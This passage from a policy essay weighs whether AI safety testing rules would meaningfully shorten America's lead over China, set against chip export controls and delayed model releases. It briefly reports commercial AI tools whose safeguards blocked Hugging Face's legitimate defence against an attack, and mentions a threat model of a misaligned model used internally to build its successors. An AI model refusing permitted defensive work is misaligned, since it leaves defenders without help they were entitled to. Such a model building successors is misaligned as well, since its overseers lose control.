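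The essay then compares this with the American advantage in computing power. If American companies could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the rules would cost

ln(10/9.8) / ln(10) ≈ 0.9%

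of that lead, or about three to six days.

By the same calculation, selling advanced chips to China would shorten the American lead far more. Alexander cites an estimate that large chip exports could reduce the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. A drop from tenfold to twofold would remove 70% of the lead, or 8 to 17 months. These figures are very rough, since measured gaps between Chinese and American models are shorter than the one to two years the calculation assumes. But the comparison is awkward for Sacks, who, according to Alexander, has worked to weaken export controls while opposing safety rules because of China.

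Alexander's 1% is an informal estimate based on conversations. It covers the reporting and testing requirements in laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not a mandatory waiting period. A 90-day review could cost very little and still delay a release by two months, so the 1% figure is a good answer to claims that testing is too expensive, but not to Sacks's complaint about the 90-day draft.

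### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Even if a rule does shorten the lead, the harm has to be greater than the benefit. Suppose the rule raises the chance of losing the lead by p and lowers the chance of an AI disaster by q. If losing the lead would do harm L and the disaster would do harm H, the argument against the rule succeeds only if

pL > qH.

Someone who thinks losing the lead would be twice as bad as the disaster should still accept the rule if q is more than twice p. The length of the lead affects p but is weak evidence about the other three quantities.

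Sacks addressed the size of the danger on Fox Business, where he said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe and compared the fear of AI to a moral panic, though he also described Mythos as at the level of a cyber weapon. For someone who thinks q or H is close to zero, even a small risk to the lead is enough reason to reject the rule.

Many supporters of testing agree that losing the lead would be very harmful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) replies that a "lead in AI" is too vague to support such conclusions. A country might lead in cyberattacks, robotics or the use of AI in factories, and an advantage on a benchmark might disappear with the next release. Bauschard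 would worry about a specific advantage, such as being able to attack American weapons systems in a way the United States could not counter. Kimi K3's first place for web page code was not that kind of advantage.

A rule might also protect the lead. Alexander points out that safety laws can require companies to secure their model weights, which makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. According to The Daily Beast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy for research, Emil Michael, feared that too little regulation could lead to carelessness that rivals would exploit. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes the argument that China's progress depends on the pace of American progress. If Chinese developers can advance only by learning from American releases, delaying those releases will slow them down too.

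Frazier and Rozenshtein also warn that a government without an orderly process would respond hastily and excessively to an AI-enabled attack. A modest rule now could therefore prevent a longer delay later. It would do so only if it made an attack less likely or the response calmer, and nobody can yet measure either effect.

Many Republican voters seem to disagree that any delay is too risky. Kahn reports a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 79% of Republican voters supported government testing before release, and 87% supported a power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and a poll can't settle whether delay or release without testing is the greater risk.

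### When the public gap is the right measure

The gap between released models is the right measure for market share, because customers can't buy a better model that Anthropic, for example, keeps internal. Lawfare reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. By 2026 their share was about 61% among the leading models.

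But price probably explains much of that change. Tom's Hardware reports that in one set of tests, GLM-5.2 cost $2.40 per task and Fable 5 cost $31. Releasing an expensive American model earlier would not necessarily have persuaded users to pay 13 times as much.

The public gap also matters for security, because most attackers can only use models they can buy, download or steal. In another interview, Sacks said that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese models would have advanced cyber abilities within about six months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). This may be the best argument against relying on American testing rules. If anyone can soon download an equally dangerous Chinese model, a rule that binds only American companies prevents misuse for a few months at most.

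Those months can still be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If attackers did not yet have a comparable model, delaying the wider release gave defenders time to fix their software. A shorter lead gives defenders less time, which makes that time more valuable.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Duncan writes that Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI tools against the July attack on its systems, but the tools' safeguards blocked the work, so the company turned to a Chinese model.

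Claims about private models are also hard to check and often help the people who make them. A company might exaggerate its private models to attract investors, or to persuade a government that the country would stay ahead even with new rules. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, claimed that its newest model was as good as Mythos at finding security flaws. The Miami Herald's *A new, free Chinese AI model is rattling U.S. tech investors* notes that outsiders couldn't test this because they had no access to Mythos. Other people can repeat a comparison between public models, which is a good reason to report the public gap even when it understates the lead.

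Late release also has drawbacks unrelated to China. The AI Futures Project's essay *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes) argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less prepared for what AI can do, concentrates power in a few companies, and keeps better tools from outside safety researchers. On this view, the greatest danger comes from using a misaligned model internally to build its successors, so a check before public release could come too late. The essay therefore recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

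The AI Futures writer tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, but accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The writer also acknowledges that public models help rivals with their own research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing them. Sacks also objects to delayed releases, but he wants AI development to continue quickly, while the writer wants it to slow down.

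Finally, correcting the lead by a month or two might not change the decision. Suppose a government would accept a 30-day delay as long as the country remained at least three months ahead. It would approve the rule whether the lead was five months or six. The correction would matter only if the uncorrected lead was less than four months, as it was for Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Someone who believes that every month counts would reject the rule with or without the correction.

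### Similar leads, opposite policies

People who roughly agree about the length of the lead still recommend very different policies.

| Source | Date in 2026 | American lead over China | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 May | At least several months | Tighten chip export controls and stop distillation |
| Sacks | 8 June | Six to nine months | Avoid an agency that approves models |
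| Amodei | 30 November | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Slow development by law and keep export controls |
| Lifland | 1 December | Far less than the many years needed | Pause AI research and seek an agreement with China |

Sacks wants to preserve as much of the lead as possible, while Amodei is willing to use it for safety work. Bauschard summarises Amodei's September essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because China would otherwise move ahead. Amodei also wrote in that essay that an extra "year or two" for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of 6 to 12 months is too short to provide that on its own, which helps explain why he also wants export controls and, where possible, coordination with China.

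In May, Anthropic had proposed lengthening the lead through stricter chip controls and an end to distillation, which it argued could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also warned that a very close race could make governments reluctant to pass safety rules, which fairly describes what happened to the 90-day draft a week later. Anthropic would benefit if rules held back its Chinese competitors, but the proposal is consistent with its view that a longer lead would leave more time for safety.

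Some members of Congress also want to protect the lead by restricting China. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, the Republican Tim Scott said the United States "cannot afford to let China or any other adversary gain a technological ...". IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Democrat Elizabeth Warren criticised the shipment of millions more American chips to China. Two weeks later, Representative Brian Mast called for legislation to keep such chips from China, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). A chip ban doesn't require American companies to delay releases, so lawmakers can support it whatever they think of safety testing.

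Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about the value of export controls from the same gap. When DeepSeek's models came close to American ones in early 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay quoted by ChinaTalk, that this made the controls "even more existentially important". Lawfare treats the narrowing gap as a sign that the controls failed, and suggests that they may have pushed China to develop cheaper models of its own.

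Lifland thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower development. No plausible American lead would allow that, so Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused and was determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Unreleased models might then let the United States go a month or two slower, but they could not replace an agreement with China.
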